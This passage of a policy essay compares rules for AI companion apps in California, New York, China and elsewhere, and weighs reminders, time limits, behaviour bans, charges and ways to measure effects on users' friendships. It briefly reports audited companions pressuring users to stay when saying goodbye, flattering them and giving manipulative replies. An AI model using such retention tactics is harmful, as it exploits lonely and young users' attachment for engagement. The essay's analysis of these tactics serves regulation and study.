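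Some users worry about the companion as well as themselves. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wanted to be sure that the companion could go on if the user were no longer there. They argue that relationships with AI have no natural end, and that simply programming one could hurt. Children were upset when their neglected Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died. Some well-kept Tamagotchis instead found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy ending like this might make parting from a companion easier.

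An early draft of China's rules on AI companions required companies to handle shutdowns openly and responsibly, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. That might mean giving users several months' notice and a chance to save old conversations. Isolated users would also need help finding other companionship before the service closed.

### The rules so far

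Most new rules protect children, although almost all the experiments on AI and human contact studied adults.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Breaks and time limits | How the companion may behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Must have a protocol for users at risk of suicide |
| California, SB 1119 | Most duties start in July 2027 | For minors, one hour a session and two hours a day by default | For minors, no romance, excessive flattery or discouraging breaks |
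| New York, 2025 law | In force | Notice that it isn't human, at the start and every three hours, for everyone | Must refer users at risk of suicide to crisis services |
| New York, 2026 law | Starts in January 2027 | None | Twelve "unsafe" features banned for minors |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | Break reminder after two hours, for everyone | No inducing dependence or damaging real relationships |

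California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The state's second law, SB 1119, keeps this definition. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. This matters because far more people use ChatGPT for company than use dedicated apps.

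New York's newer law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), goes further and covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). That same month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

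Congress has moved more slowly. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, according to Senator Hawley's office. In June the House voted 267 to 117 for a broader bill that would require parental controls for chatbots. *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the dispute over that bill. In August a Senate committee approved a rival package with "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026).

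China's rules are the broadest. Five government bodies published them in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and they took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, 2026). Just Security reports that companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must warn users of any age about overdependence.

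The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, as the Bennett School article pointed out in October 2025, so they don't apply to a companion that infers Ana's mood from what she types. Britain's Online Safety Act concentrates on harmful content and child protection, and the article argues that it doesn't address how companions encourage people to believe the AI cares about them.

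### Reminders and time limits

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are meant to limit attachment. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes the legislator Alex Bores, who argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. The Bennett School article doubts that disclosure alone will do much, and quotes a Reddit user who knows their partner is an AI and still considers the relationship real. In the earlier loneliness experiments, people also felt better after chatting with a companion they knew was software.

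A reminder every three hours would rarely appear, because Character.AI users in the year-long study typically chatted for less than an hour a day. Even the short chats in the French trial made people lonelier. New York's notice at the start of the day's first conversation would reach people who chat briefly, but they could soon learn to ignore it. Neither the French nor the Stanford trial tested reminders, but a company could easily do so by showing them to a random half of its users.

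California's time limits are stricter, but two hours a day is more than three times the 35 minutes that Americans aged 15 to 24 spend socialising. The limit also applies separately to each company, so a teenager who reaches it can open another company's app. The limit should mainly affect the heaviest users, who aren't necessarily the most dependent.

Limits that adults set for themselves would be easier to justify. A companion app could offer the kind that worked in Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment, and anyone who didn't want a limit would lose nothing.

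### Bans on particular behaviour

The experiments give more support to rules about how companions behave, since pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, flattering them and speaking warmly all had measurable effects. California will require providers to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from flattering children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks or asking them for purchases "to maintain the relationship". New York's law also covers emotional appeals and flattery.

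Regulators could check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit with simulated minors' accounts. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. If a court counted each of PolyBuzz's 118 manipulative replies as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be nearly $3 million. California instead relies on independent audits every two years, but the first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until January 2029.

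Some of the bans could also stop a companion from helping. Under New York's law, a minor's companion may not use personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. So if a girl tells her companion on Monday that she has quarrelled with a friend, it can't ask on Tuesday whether they have made up. Such reminders are among the few ways a companion might lead to more human contact. When the companion suddenly loses its memory in January, a teenager who has confided in it for a year may feel much as if the company had withdrawn it.

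California law will turn memory off for minors by default but let a parent turn it back on. This works less well for children who are afraid of their parents, because the settings can't be changed unless a parent links an account. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, however, the law lets the company connect the child directly to a crisis line without telling the parents.

A complete ban would leave such a girl without the companion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have restricted minors' access, arguing that young people need to prepare for a world full of AI. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also warns against cutting children off from useful tools, and The Record reports that civil liberties groups consider the GUARD Act too broad. A ban might do little harm to a teenager with close friends,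 and could even help a whole class see more of one another, but it would mainly harm the few who have nobody else to confide in.

Rules for minors also affect adults, because companies must find out who is a minor. California makes them either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a minor. New York requires them to offer at least one way of checking age that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. Someone who is embarrassed about using a companion may still prefer not to use one if it involves an age check.

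### Charging for time

An hourly charge would raise the price directly. Ana values an hour of her time at $20, so a $1 charge would raise the full price of an hour with her companion by 5%. In the invented week when she switched easily between people and AI, that would give her about five more minutes of human contact. In the week when the companion drew her away from television, it would make almost no difference.

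The charge would weigh most on people who place a low dollar value on their time. For a widow who values an empty afternoon at $5 an hour, it would raise the total cost of using the AI, including her time, by 20%, and she might go back to sitting in silence instead of going out. The Stanford ban worked somewhat like a charge and increased human contact, but the trial left out people who would have demanded more money to give up AI.

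A levy on the provider could be far smaller. The advertising company in the earlier example makes 3 cents on each extra hour, so a levy of 4 cents an hour would turn that into a 1-cent loss and remove its reason to prolong chats. The company might respond by ending the free version, which would again hurt poorer users most. Governments could exempt services for people who live alone, or fund a companion themselves. The Bennett School article notes that the UK Council for Psychotherapy has called for investment in public AI companions. A public service would need a better measure of success than hours of use, or it would have the same incentive to prolong chats as a company funded by advertising.

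### Counting dinners

Neither California nor New York will require companies to find out whether their users see other people less. From July 2027, California will collect the number of times each company refers users to crisis services. The risk assessments under California's second law cover physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, along with privacy and discrimination. But a company may not notice any of these harms in a teenager who slowly stops seeing friends. China forbids AI companions that damage real relationships, but this rule is hard to enforce unless somebody measures those relationships.

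Companies could cheaply measure how AI companions affect users' relationships. They could ask a random sample of users how many dinners they had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends, then compare the answers across versions of the companion. An app with millions of users could easily survey enough people to detect even a small difference. To protect privacy, companies could let people decline and publish only averages. The results would also give companies a reason to keep a version that people used less if it led to more dinners with friends.

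### Making friends easier to see

Public money could instead reduce the time it takes to see other people. Ana's dinner takes four and a half hours, of which three are spent with her friend. If a café or community centre opened nearby and halved the time she spends travelling and arranging to meet, the same three hours together would take three and three-quarter hours in total. In the week when she switched easily between people and AI, her human contact would rise from 2.7 hours to about 3.6. In the week when the companion drew her away from television, it would rise from 4.4 hours to about 5.7. Unlike a charge on AI, a meeting place helps whether the companion is a substitute or a complement, and it also helps friends who have never used an AI companion.

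These gains come from the invented model, and a real café might stand empty. The best evidence for this approach is UBC's experiment with students who texted a classmate. A university could introduce new students to one another this way for almost nothing. Housebound people would gain little from a new café. They would need transport or a visitor, and many would still want an AI companion for the hours between outings or visits.
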